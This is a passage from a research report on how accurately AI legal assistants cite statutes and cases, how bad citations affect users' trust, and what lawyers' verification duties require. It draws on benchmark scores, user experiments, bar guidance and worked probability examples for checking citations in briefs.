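Each point earns 1, 0.5 or 0, except the case's existence, which earns only 1 or 0. The researchers multiply the three scores for each citation and average the results over the report. For example, a citation scores 0.25 if the case is real (1), the description leaves out a key condition (0.5) and the case only partly supports the statement (0.5). Because the scores are multiplied, a zero on any point gives the whole citation a zero. Averaging the three scores would instead give 0.67 to a real, accurately described case that was irrelevant to the matter.

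Li and colleagues call the result a "trust" score, but it measures the citations in a report. The researchers did not ask lawyers whether they believed the reports or would rely on them.

One report shows why fidelity needs its own test. It cited a real appeal judgment about a family property agreement and stated that the court had treated a clause transferring land-use rights as a gift contract. In fact, one of the parties had made that argument and the court had rejected it. A lawyer who looked up the case number would find the right parties, the right dispute and the words "gift contract" in the judgment. She would have to read the court's reasoning to see that the case is authority for the opposite view.

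Another report cited an article of the old Contract Law to show that a gift of property in a divorce agreement can't be revoked. The article exists, but it doesn't support that claim. Its general rule is that a donor may revoke a gift before transferring the property, and its exceptions do not mention divorce.

Li and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3.6-Plus, more search tools in stages to see how the tools affected its citations. They then had a model use the results of the citation checks to revise the reports written with statute and case search. "Evidence support" in the table measures how much legal authority a report supplies for each point, whether or not the citations are good.

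| Version | Evidence support | Trust score | Case citations in 72 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.32 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Statute search | 0.34 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Statute and case search | 0.49 | 0.74 | 146 |
| Statute, case and web search | 0.42 | 0.74 | 73 |
| Statute and case search, revised for existence only | 0.45 | 0.81 | 104 |
| Statute and case search, revised for all three points | 0.42 | 0.89 | 74 |

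Adding case search raised evidence support from 0.34 to 0.49, partly because a subtopic earns full marks for its authorities only if the report cites at least three, including a statute and a case. Without case search, the 72 reports contained two case citations, so almost no subtopic could earn full marks.

The same 146 cases, among nearly a thousand citations, lowered the trust score from 0.80 to 0.74 because the model handled them worse than statutes. Citations to statutes and other rules averaged 0.94 for existence, 0.94 for fidelity and 0.88 for applicability, while cases averaged 0.80, 0.81 and 0.83. Multiplying those averages gives a rough score of 0.79 for statutes and 0.54 for cases. A statute's rule is usually in the article itself, while a judgment mixes the court's view with the parties' arguments and the facts, as the gift case shows. Some of the roughly 29 cases the checker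 could not find may also have been real but missing from its databases.

The version without case search had a higher trust score because it cited hardly any cases. A research report that ignores the case law is of limited use, so the higher score doesn't mean the lawyer was better off without case search.

Revising the reports worked better when the feedback covered all three points. Removing sources that the checker could not find raised the trust score to 0.81, but the remaining cases were, on average, less accurately described and less applicable than before. Feedback on all three points raised the score to 0.89, though about half the case citations disappeared in the process and evidence support fell to 0.42. The gain is probably real but overstated, because the same method supplied the feedback and scored the revised reports.

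A report with no citations gets a trust score of 1.0, and every report counts equally, however many sources it cites. Farui, a Chinese legal product, had the highest trust score of the seven systems in the main comparison, at 0.91. But its citations averaged only 0.66 for whether the cited statute or rule exists, the lowest of the seven. Its bad citations were presumably concentrated in a few reports. A vendor that advertised only the trust score would therefore mislead buyers, even if the score was accurate. Li and colleagues guard against this by multiplying the trust score by the sum of coverage and evidence support, and Farui came last by a long way on that combined measure.

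The automatic scoring did better here than in the L-MARS study. A legal expert checked 837 of its judgments and gave the same label 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. The expert had helped write the checker's rules, so this agreement shows that the checker followed the rules, not that the rules were right. One rule looks doubtful because it gives a statute that is no longer in force half marks for existence, so a correct citation to the old law in an older case would lose half its score.

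### What the scores leave out

Every measure so far starts from what the answer contains. If an assistant cites three sound cases in which courts enforced a clause but omits a later decision in which a court refused to, precision, recall, F1 and the trust score can all still be 1. Citing the later decision could not have raised these scores, but citing it incorrectly could have lowered them.

Li and colleagues' coverage score measures omissions only of points on a list drawn up beforehand. An omitted contrary case would count only if somebody had already found it and listed it. In open research, the person making the list can't be sure she has found everything, and neither can the assistant.

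Omissions are easier to measure when all the sources are in one document. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, had DeepSeek V3 read Italian tax judgments and list the authorities that mattered to each legal issue. Two tax law experts made their own lists for a sample of 50 judgments. Recall, the share of an expert's citations that the model also found, falls when the model leaves out an important case. It was 70% against one expert's full set and 81% against the other's.

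The study also shows that software can do part of citation checking well, but not all of it. Before filtering, 11.7% of the model's citations were invented, many of them supposed legal principles. A program then searched the judgment for each citation's wording, standard identifier, or number and year. This filter cut the share of invented citations to 0.9% and removed only 3% of the valid ones. The two invented citations that remained happened to share a number and year with something in the text.

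Choosing the citations that mattered was harder. On 20 judgments that both experts read, their choices matched with an F1 of 97%, while DeepSeek V3 scored about 74% against either expert. Most of its wrong choices were real citations from the judgment that were irrelevant to the issue. The experts also found that about a fifth of its explanations of why the judge had cited a source were wrong. The researchers chose this cheap model to process more than 300,000 judgments, so a stronger one might come closer to the experts. The experts had also worked out their guidelines together, which must account for some of their agreement.

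Deciding whether a document is still in force also takes judgment. Shah and colleagues' study of replaced internet standards included some that a later document had amended but not replaced. The models usually identified these as still valid, and in every case where one didn't, the two documents had almost identical titles. A lease and its amendment are likely to have nearly identical titles too, but an amendment that changes only the rent leaves clause 14 in force.

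Applicability is even harder to score in a system of precedent. Verma's test scores support as yes or no, and doesn't cover whether a case is binding, how closely its facts match, or how later courts have treated it. Suppose a court has enforced a 45-day notice clause against a shop, and an assistant cites the case in an answer about a tenant who rents a flat. The case exists, the assistant describes it accurately, and the wording fits. Whether it applies depends on how much the court's reasoning relied on the shop being a business, which the opinion may not make clear. Two good lawyers could disagree about that until another court decides it, so a benchmark with one correct label would only record the opinion of whoever chose the label.

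## What experiments show about citations and trust

A wrong citation lowers an answer's score, but it may not lower anyone's trust in the answer. To test this, researchers would have to show people the same correct answer with different sources and ask how much they trust it. Trust here is an attitude, unlike reliance, which means acting on the answer. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment with lawyers. The evidence comes from the public, users of AI search and academic experts, and most of it suggests that a wrong source reduces trust only slightly unless the reader notices the error.

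### The same answer with one bad link

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the closest test, an experiment with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Each person read nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and vaccines, and rated each one for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The trust score was the average of the five ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some participants saw the answers without links, while 785 saw the same text with clickable links. The links raised the trust score by 0.09 points, a small but statistically significant amount.

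For those 785 people, the researchers also replaced one link with a bad one in each of three answers, picked at random for each person. On five topics the bad link was broken, like a citation to clause 31 of a lease that has no clause 31. On two others it led to a real but irrelevant page, like a citation to the lease's repairs clause for a point about something else. The text of the answers stayed the same. The ranges below, calculated from the published standard errors, show roughly which true effects are consistent with the data.

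| Bad link | Change in trust | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | −0.021 | −0.05 to +0.01 |
| Broken | −0.021 | −0.05 to +0.01 |
| Irrelevant | −0.009 | −0.14 to +0.12 |

So broken links had little or no effect on these readers. The result for irrelevant pages is much less certain, because it rests on only two subjects. The data can't rule out a fall of 0.14 points, which would more than cancel the benefit of having links. This matters for legal work because a real but irrelevant source is harder to catch than a broken link.

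Most participants probably never noticed the bad links. People who had links made about 0.33 more clicks per page than people without them, so even if every extra click opened a link, they opened about one for every three pages. Li and Aral also found no sign that a bad link in the first answer, where participants spent the most time, lowered trust in that answer or later ones.

The participants had little reason to check the links, since they received $2.40 for a survey that took about 14 minutes and nothing depended on whether the answers were right. Five of the seven answers in this comparison were about contested policy questions, so they were not simply right or wrong, as "45 days" is. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree, which suggests that they might affect lawyers less. About a third of the participants had never used AI search, and people who have used it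 for years may have learned to be more careful.

### Random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 lay participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got valid citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got random citations taken from other people's questions. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed its web address when the participant moved the mouse over it.

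After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and that random citations lowered it by 0.268 compared with valid ones. The net effect of random citations is therefore:

0.394 − 0.268 = +0.126

The paper describes this as an increase in trust that held even for random citations, but it reports no separate test of the 0.126. The group sizes and the spread of the ratings imply a margin of error of about ±0.2, so random citations may not have raised trust at all. The true margin is probably wider, because the published regression doesn't account for each person having given ten ratings. This omission also weakens the evidence that random citations raised trust less than valid ones.

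Increasing the number of citations from one to five made little difference. Answers with one citation averaged 8.10 and answers with five averaged 8.17, compared with 7.73 for answers with none.

The researchers attached the valid citations after GPT-4 had written each answer, so these citations were all post-rationalized. Participants had no way to know this, and they trusted the answers with valid citations the most.

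### Why checking and low trust go together

Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, which is far less than a lawyer does when she opens a case and reads it. About 42% of the people who saw citations did this at least once. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, a decrease the abstract calls "significant".

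Doubt may have led people to check, although that wording suggests that checking lowered their trust. A lawyer who thinks 45 days looks short is more likely to open the lease than one who expected 45 days. Ding and colleagues also explain the result this way. They treat trust as the opposite of monitoring, in the sense that someone who trusts a mechanic doesn't stand over him while he works.

Something else could also have caused both the checking and the lower trust. For example, people who know a subject well may be harder to satisfy and more curious about where an answer came from. The study recorded only one trust rating per answer, so it can't show whether a person's trust changed after checking. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to choose at random which readers open the source, and record trust ratings before and after.

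Two other results suggest that checking explains little of the effect. Random-citation answers that participants checked averaged 7.55, about 0.6 below the estimated level for valid citations. If participants checked a tenth of the answers with random citations, those answers would account for only about 0.06 of the 0.268-point gap. The rest would come from answers where nobody had looked at the address, and chance differences between the two groups of participants could explain much of it. The researchers also found no significant drop in trust over the next few answers after participants checked a random citation, though they had expected one.

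### Choosing between two answers

In Miroyan, Wu and colleagues' *Search Arena* (2025), people put their own questions to two anonymous AI search tools on a public website and voted for the answer they preferred. Between March and May 2025 the site collected about 12,000 votes. For roughly 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the page cited for it and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting.

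The researchers then estimated how each kind of citation was related to the votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Suppose two answers would otherwise split the votes evenly. If one of them has an advantage of one unit in supporting citations, on the study's adjusted scale, its expected share is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.29) ≈ 57.2%

The same advantage in irrelevant citations gives 56.7%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect in either direction.

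Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, although they describe their analysis as purely correlational. The votes don't establish that conclusion, because the two answers differed in content as well as in citations. An answer that makes more claims will usually have more citations of every kind, so some users may have been voting for the detail. Votes also measure preference, and a person can prefer the more useful of two answers without trusting either.

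The irrelevant citations were often hard to spot because some pages were on a related subject and some claims departed only slightly from what the page contained. Users did seem to react to visible details such as the website's name. They were somewhat less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia, and somewhat more likely to choose ones that cited technical sites or community blogs.

Academic experts behaved differently in Hou, Daumé and colleagues' *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026). The study covered 169 comparisons in which 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise chose between two answers to a scientific question. Some answers cited numbers that were missing from the reference list, or listed references that the text never cited. For each standard deviation of extra mismatches, an annotator was about 10 percentage points less likely to choose the answer.

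A mismatch of this kind is like a brief that cites a case in its argument but omits it from the table of authorities. The reader can see the error without opening any source, and the case might still support the argument. The result therefore shows that experts may penalize careless citing, but it has no direct bearing on citations to a real clause that doesn't support the claim, such as one that turns out to be about repairs.

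The result is also fragile because every comparison was between the same two AI models, and the analysis didn't control for which one wrote which answer. If one model produced most of the mismatches and also wrote worse answers, some of the 10-point effect would be due to answer quality rather than the mismatches. Answer length had a larger effect, at about 21 points.

In the same comparisons by experts, an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 6.5 points less likely to win when the variety of sources was held constant. In a much larger set of 12,249 comparisons by researchers, the drop was 3.5 points. In *Search Arena*, by contrast, answers with more citations tended to get more votes.

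### Telling readers about the sources

Readers can also learn about a problem by being told. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers and asked which they trusted more. The better answer in each pair drew on relevant passages, while the other came from the model's memory or covered only part of the subject. The workers then saw the same pair again with an accurate explanation of each answer's sources or coverage, such as a note that an answer from memory "has no traceable origin".

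The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases they switched from trusting the worse answer more to trusting the better one more, most often when the explanation linked each statement to a source or warned that there was none.

This is good evidence that explanations influenced these workers, but the answers in each pair differed in quality as well as in their sources. Workers who switched might have been reacting to the missing sources, or they might have read the text more closely the second time. They might also have guessed the expected reply, because they saw the same question again right after a warning. Six workers who completed every part of the study supplied 60% of the 300 comparisons.

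The workers' comments suggest that the importance of sources also depends on the subject. One worker distrusted an answer because its numbers couldn't be verified without citations, while others thought subjective questions didn't need sources. The study included questions such as which Marvel film is the best. Few legal questions are like that, so sources would presumably matter more to a lawyer.

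Showing the evidence for each claim can also lower trust. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 participants worked on scholarly questions with an ordinary AI interface and with one that matched claims to evidence. They trusted the model moderately less with the second interface, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that some participants may have trusted the display itself even as they became more sceptical of the model. Several also made few edits because they were short of time.

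### Does noticing explain the pattern?

Put side by side, the results fit the idea that a wrong source costs trust mainly when people notice it.

| Study | Who judged | Problem with the source | Visible without opening or checking it? | Same answer text? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | 785 US adults | One broken or irrelevant link | No | Yes | No detectable change |
| Ding and colleagues | 303 lay participants | Random web addresses | No | No | Less trust than with valid citations |
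| Miroyan and colleagues | Users of a public website | Page irrelevant to the claim | No | No | Almost the same preference as for supporting pages |
| Hou and colleagues | 31 academic experts | Citations and reference list disagree | Yes | No | Less likely to be chosen |
| Łajewska and Balog | 21 crowd workers | No traceable source, or poor coverage | Yes, once explained | No | Better answer trusted more often |

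But the visible and hidden problems appear in different studies, with different people doing different tasks. The experts had professional knowledge and were asked to judge quality, unlike most of the participants in Li and Aral's experiment. Experts might penalize bad sources more because of their expertise, whether or not the problem is easy to see. None of these studies showed the same readers the same answer with the same bad source, once with the problem hidden and once with it visible.

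Another part of Li and Aral's experiment comes closest. It gave 817 people the same answers without links but with coloured highlighting. Orange meant that Google had found content likely to differ from the statement, or had found nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points compared with plain AI answers. Trust was 0.338 points lower for pages with only orange highlighting than for pages that also marked well-supported statements in green. Both effects are far larger than the 0.021-point effect of a bad link that readers had to discover themselves. However, an orange mark also suggests that the statement may be false, so people may have doubted the answer as well as its source.

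The random-citation experiment fits the pattern least well. Participants trusted answers with random citations less, even though they seldom looked at the addresses, and they didn't lose trust in later answers after looking. Either something other than noticing that the citations were random lowered their trust, or the difference was partly chance. Moving a mouse over a link is also a poor measure of noticing, because a web address often doesn't show whether the page supports the claim.

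On this evidence, the most likely explanation is that trust depends on whether users notice bad citations, but nobody has tested this directly. If it is right, stable trust in a legal tool is weak evidence that its citations are good. A firm whose lawyers seldom open the sources could report high satisfaction with a tool that often cites the wrong clause.

### What studies of lawyers have measured

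*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024), the closest experiment with lawyers, varied the supposed author of a document but not its sources. The researchers asked 33 lawyers and 42 law students, recruited mainly through a Czech university, to rate two short documents in which a debtor acknowledges unpaid rent. People had written both, but the researchers labelled one as AI-generated and the other as human-crafted, and swapped the labels for half the participants.

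On a scale from 1 to 5, the documents averaged 4.69 for correctness with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. The lawyers' averages were 4.55 and 4.24, a smaller gap than the students', although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The label changed how correct the documents seemed, even though it had no bearing on whether they were correct. A wrong citation might also make a correct answer seem less correct, and with better reason, since a citation, unlike the label, is supposed to be evidence.

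The paper also cites a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. If lawyers react the same way, they could lose more trust in an AI assistant than in a junior colleague after noticing a bad citation. But the finding may not apply to misgrounded answers, because the mistakes in the experiment were wrong forecasts, while a misgrounded answer is correct but its citation doesn't support it.

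Other experiments changed who gave the advice or whether people had AI at all. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people were more willing to act on legal advice from ChatGPT than from UK lawyers. *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports a randomized trial in which law students worked with a RAG-based legal tool, with a general reasoning model, or without AI. According to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), 127 students took part, and both tools improved the quality of their work on four of six assignments. The trial's public registration, Barry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), lists productivity and quality as the outcomes, so the trial can't show whether the students trusted the tools' sources. In the American Arbitration Association's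 podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes another trial, which measured how well law students reasoned after using AI.

The survey in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* comes closer to showing how noticing fabricated citations affects checking. Law students who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had never met one. The researchers suggest that students start checking after being caught out. Equally, students who check more may find more fabrications, and a survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. Williams concludes more broadly that no body of evidence yet exists for deciding when lawyers can rely on legal AI.

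### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would give practising lawyers a set of documents and an AI assistant's answer that independent experts had confirmed as correct. Every lawyer would read the same words, for example that the tenant must give 45 days' notice. The researchers would decide at random which citation each lawyer saw:

- clause 14, which supports the answer
- clause 9, which is about repairs
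- clause 31, which doesn't exist
- no citation

They would also randomly vary how easy the problem is to notice. Half the lawyers in each of the first three groups would see the cited clause next to the answer, or a notice that the lease has no such clause. The other half would have to open the lease to check. If trust depends on noticing the problem, citing clause 9 should lower trust much more when the clause's text is on the screen.

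The lawyers would then rate their trust in the answer and in the assistant separately, because a bad citation could affect the two differently. A lawyer who sees that clause 9 is about repairs may reasonably doubt that 45 days is right, so her lower rating wouldn't show that she minds a wrong source as such. The researchers should therefore tell everyone that experts have confirmed the 45 days, then ask for both ratings again. If trust in the answer recovers but trust in the assistant doesn't, the lawyers still hold the wrong source against the assistant despite knowing the answer is right. If both recover, they were treating the citation only as a clue to whether the answer was true.

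Researchers could use two more groups to test whether lawyers care how the assistant reached its answer. Both groups would see a correct citation to clause 14. Because the lawyers couldn't tell from the citation how it was produced, the researchers would tell one group that the assistant had read the clause before answering, and the other that it had answered from memory and found the clause afterwards.

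Hou and colleagues have already used part of this design, with AI models in place of human judges. They altered only the answers' reference lists. Scrambling the titles or giving wrong years made the models 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the links, so that titles no longer matched their web addresses, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. The models are a poor substitute for lawyers because they couldn't open the sources and hadn't shown the experts' clear dislike of mismatched citations.

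The main obstacle is the number of lawyers. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups is:

lawyers per group ≈ 16 × (spread of ratings ÷ difference to detect)²

In Li and Aral's group with links, the standard deviation was about 1.2 points after adjusting for participants' characteristics. With that standard deviation, detecting a half-point difference would take 16 × (1.2 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 92 lawyers per group. The main design has seven groups, because an answer without a citation has nothing to display, so it needs about 640 lawyers, compared with the 33 in Harasta and colleagues' study.

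Having each lawyer rate several answers would reduce that number, but a lawyer who notices one bad citation may start checking the rest. The researchers could put the bad citation at a random point among good ones and use the ratings before it as a baseline. The ratings after it would show whether it lowers a lawyer's ratings of later answers, and counting the sources she opens would show whether her behaviour changes too.

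They should also use many different legal questions and decide in advance what drop in trust would be too small to matter. Otherwise the result could be inconclusive, like the one for irrelevant links, where two subjects were too few to tell a harmless citation from a damaging one.

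## How much checking lawyers owe and what checking catches

Lawyers have to check an AI assistant's output whether or not they trust it. How much they have to check depends on where they practise, but none of the rules and guidance discussed here requires an answer to have come from the source it cites.

### What the rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how its model rules apply to generative AI. A lawyer must reasonably understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and how much she must verify depends on the tool and the task. According to Williams, the opinion lets her check less if earlier testing gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". So if she has checked an assistant's answers on 500 leases and found them all correct, she may check the next lease more lightly. The opinion doesn't specify how many tests are enough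 or what error rate is acceptable.

New York's court rule on AI, 22 NYCRR Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. The order that created it, the New York State Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), allows lawyers and parties to use AI in court papers without disclosing it. The order also includes a model rule that each court may adopt or ignore. Under that model rule, anyone who uses AI must "carefully review" the paper and make sure that none of its cases, statutes or other contents are invented, and their signature certifies that they have done so. A notice to lawyers, the New York State Unified Court System's *New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nevertheless presents this review as a requirement of the new rule itself.

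The model rule is also narrow. An answer that cites clause 31 of the tenant's lease would break it, because the lease has no such clause. But an answer that cites clause 9, which is about repairs, for the notice period arguably contains nothing fabricated, because clause 9 exists. New York's general duties of honesty and competence may still cover that mistake.

The Bar Council's *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence software* (2024), a note for barristers in England and Wales, was last reviewed in November 2025. Under that version, barristers must verify that cited sources exist, are accurate and "actually support the propositions asserted". They have the same responsibility whether they use a specialist legal product or a general chatbot. The note isn't formal regulatory guidance, but the Bar Council describes it as reflecting current professional expectations.

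The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, issued its *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026) with effect from 18 May 2026. It tells barristers to verify references and conclusions through independent sources, and not to assume that a tool has considered everything relevant. A barrister who relies on AI without using "standard legal research processes" may break the rule against recklessly misleading people.

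England and Wales may also get new court rules. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* describes interim proposals from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts. Lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial, but would not have to disclose AI use in documents that name the lawyer responsible for them. As of mid-November 2026, the council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, listed only the interim report.

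In California, the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* require people who use generative AI for court filings to review the material for "accuracy and completeness". Whoever files it certifies that it is accurate. A brief that omits a controlling case might fail the completeness requirement, although the court may have meant only AI output that is visibly unfinished.

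A post-rationalized citation could satisfy all of these texts, as long as the source exists and supports the point. The proposal on witness statements comes closest to regulating where a text came from, presumably because a statement is supposed to be the witness's own account. The Bar Standards Board also suggests that barristers keep logs of how they generated the AI outputs they rely on. Such a log might show which documents the assistant received, but not which of them influenced the answer. Karnatak and colleagues want users to be able to find out why a system selected a source, but they propose this as a standard for AI systems, not a duty on lawyers. Imposing that duty on lawyers now would make little sense, because a lawyer can read clause 14 but has no reliable way to find out whether the model used it.

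### Duties that presuppose error rates

Williams points out that these duties concern reliance, not trust. The New York documents mention trust only briefly, as something to support or protect, and those that impose duties don't mention it at all. This is unsurprising, since the law regulates conduct rather than attitudes. Whether a lawyer has broken her duty depends on whether she read the sources her assistant cited before filing, not on how much she trusted the assistant.

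Automation researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To decide how much to check, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are, and how likely she is to notice them. Williams finds that almost no such evidence exists. Studies like the one by Magesh and colleagues measure how often particular products failed at a single point in time, but not how serious each failure was or how easily a lawyer could catch it. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

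A lawyer's own experience is a limited substitute. If she has used an assistant only to summarize short documents, she has learned little about how it handles long ones, and the model may change even if its name stays the same. Williams argues that institutions have filled the gap with procedures such as policies, training and checklists. Williams cites the firm policy that the lawyer in *Withers* ignored, and faults it for not specifying how much verification the tool and task required. The example is weak because the lawyer had not checked the citations at all, and knowing the tool's error rate would not have helped her.

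The evidence is better for technology-assisted review, where the documents are a fixed set, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and courts accept a measured rate of missed documents. Briefs are harder to assess this way because even one invented case among 40 is unacceptable, whereas a review that misses 5% of relevant emails may be acceptable.

Omissions are a more basic problem. Williams writes that reviewing the output "cannot discharge the duty, even in principle", because nothing in the output shows that a case is missing. A New York judge has called "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring controlling decisions of the state's own appeal courts, a major problem in AI-generated filings. Williams is right about the duty of competence, since a competent lawyer has to look for controlling authority. But the claim is too broad for New York's model rule, because checking everything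 in a paper is enough to make sure that none of it is fabricated.

### The case for relying on review anyway

A lawyer can check a citation without knowing the assistant's error rate. If she opens clause 14 and finds the cited "45 days", she knows that this citation is good, however often the assistant gets others wrong. She needs the error rate only to decide which citations she can safely leave unchecked. Williams accepts part of this argument, noting that a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine the output before relying on it, and that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate software.

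A person still has to judge that software's results. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 found most of the planted errors, but more than half of its flags were wrong. Human review also means a particular person has read the paper and can answer the judge's questions about it.

Lawyers can also look beyond the assistant's output. The New York City Bar advises them to supplement AI research with their own, which gives them a chance of finding what the assistant missed. In court, the opponent also has a strong reason to look for missing authority. With a contract or a letter of advice, there may be no opponent until the client is already in trouble.

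Most of the alternatives to reviewing an assistant's output are currently worse. Until somebody measures the error rates, a lawyer can review the output, use it without review, or work without AI. Williams also suggests using the tool only for the parts of the work that the lawyer can verify. For example, a lawyer could ask an assistant to find cases enforcing a clause, since she can read each one, but not rely on its answer that no court has refused to enforce it.

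New York's model rule applies equally to people without lawyers, but review is harder for them. A tenant representing herself can compare "45 days" with her lease about as well as a lawyer can, but she will find it much harder to work out whether a precedent supports her, and she may not have access to Westlaw.

### What people notice when they check

All of this assumes that people who check the evidence will notice wrong answers. The law firm Hogan Lovells criticizes the Bar Council's note for not explaining how lawyers should deal with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. An experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, shows that this tendency depends partly on what people see when they check.

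Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 American adults online and gave them answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three science news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, on matters such as where a study took place, what technology it used and what it found. The system's real answers were all correct, so the researchers also had it write plausible false ones, such as one placing a study in Alberta instead of Scotland. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were false.

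The participants had to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of 54:

- One group could open the full article.
- Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer.
- The third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer, without the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
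| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgment (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| False answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| True answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published averages. Of every 100 answers, 30 were false. The explanation group accepted 86.5 and so rejected only 13.5, which means it can't have caught more than 45% of the false ones. The accuracy figure narrows this down:

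false answers caught = (80.8 − 86.5 + 30) ÷ 2 ≈ 12 out of 30, or 40%

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. The explanation group missed most of the false answers but made up for this by accepting nearly all the true ones, which were much more common. A law firm that measured only overall accuracy could conclude that explanations were nearly as good as the full text and much faster. Asking participants how confident they were wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since all three groups were about equally confident.

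People who saw explanations also trusted the AI that produced the answers more, although they did not trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers. This doesn't show that trust caused the acceptance, because participants may have accepted more answers when the explanations seemed convincing and then concluded that the AI was reliable.

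The researchers consider passages a good compromise between speed and accuracy. But people given passages rejected more true answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm them. The format made no significant difference to accuracy on simple answers, such as the location of a study. On lists and summaries, people given the full article were more accurate than people given explanations. They were also more accurate than people given passages, though that difference could be due to chance. In legal work, a notice period is closer to a simple answer, and the holding of a long judgment is closer to a summary.

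Participants in this experiment read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told the model to justify the answer. Its explanations sometimes included objections anyway, and the researchers kept them in. A model told to look for errors might have helped more, but lawyers can meet a similar problem in practice. In Verma's test, GPT-5 was supposed to check citations, but it invented support for many of the bad ones.

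The task was not legal, and the participants were members of the public earning about $12 an hour. Lawyers have more to lose and more practice at reading closely, though a judgment is much harder to read than a news article. The experiment also tested false answers rather than bad sources for true ones. The researchers excluded responses from people who had apparently not used the material, so the results describe people who looked, whereas readers in Ding and colleagues' experiment seldom looked at the citations. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to law firms, but the main finding, that an argument that an answer is right is a poor replacement for the source, probably does.

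### Checking 40 citations

Suppose an assistant drafts a brief with 40 citations, each of which has a 95% chance of being sound. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are sound is:

0.95^40 ≈ 13%

On average, two will be bad, but errors probably cluster. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, all five bad citations were in two motions, and a check of 330 other filings by the same firm found no more fabricated cases. If errors cluster, more briefs would be entirely sound, but the bad ones would contain more errors.

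Now suppose that exactly two of the 40 are bad and the lawyer checks ten at random. She misses both if both are among the 30 she leaves out:

(30 ÷ 40) × (29 ÷ 39) ≈ 56%

She has a 44% chance of finding at least one, which should prompt her to check the rest. She has about a 6% chance of finding both in the original ten. To have a 95% chance of finding both, she would have to check 39 of the 40. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often an assistant makes mistakes, but it works poorly for clearing a particular brief for filing.

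Checking every citation doesn't guarantee a sound brief either, because a lawyer may misjudge some of them. The next table shows what would happen if lawyers caught bad citations at the rates in the CSIRO experiment, replaced every one they caught, and left the good ones alone. It again assumes that each citation starts with a 95% chance of being sound.

| What the lawyer uses to check all 40 | Bad citations caught | Chance that all 40 end up sound |
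|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 13% |
| AI explanations | 40% | 30% |
| Full text | 74% | 59% |
| Retrieved passages | 81% | 68% |

These figures are only an illustration, since lawyers may do much better than the participants did. But even a checker who catches four out of five errors would leave at least one bad citation in about a third of such briefs. At the experiment's speeds, checking 40 answers with explanations instead of the full text would save about 14 minutes, which is a small gain if it means filing a brief with an error in it.

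### How a wrong source uses up the time saved

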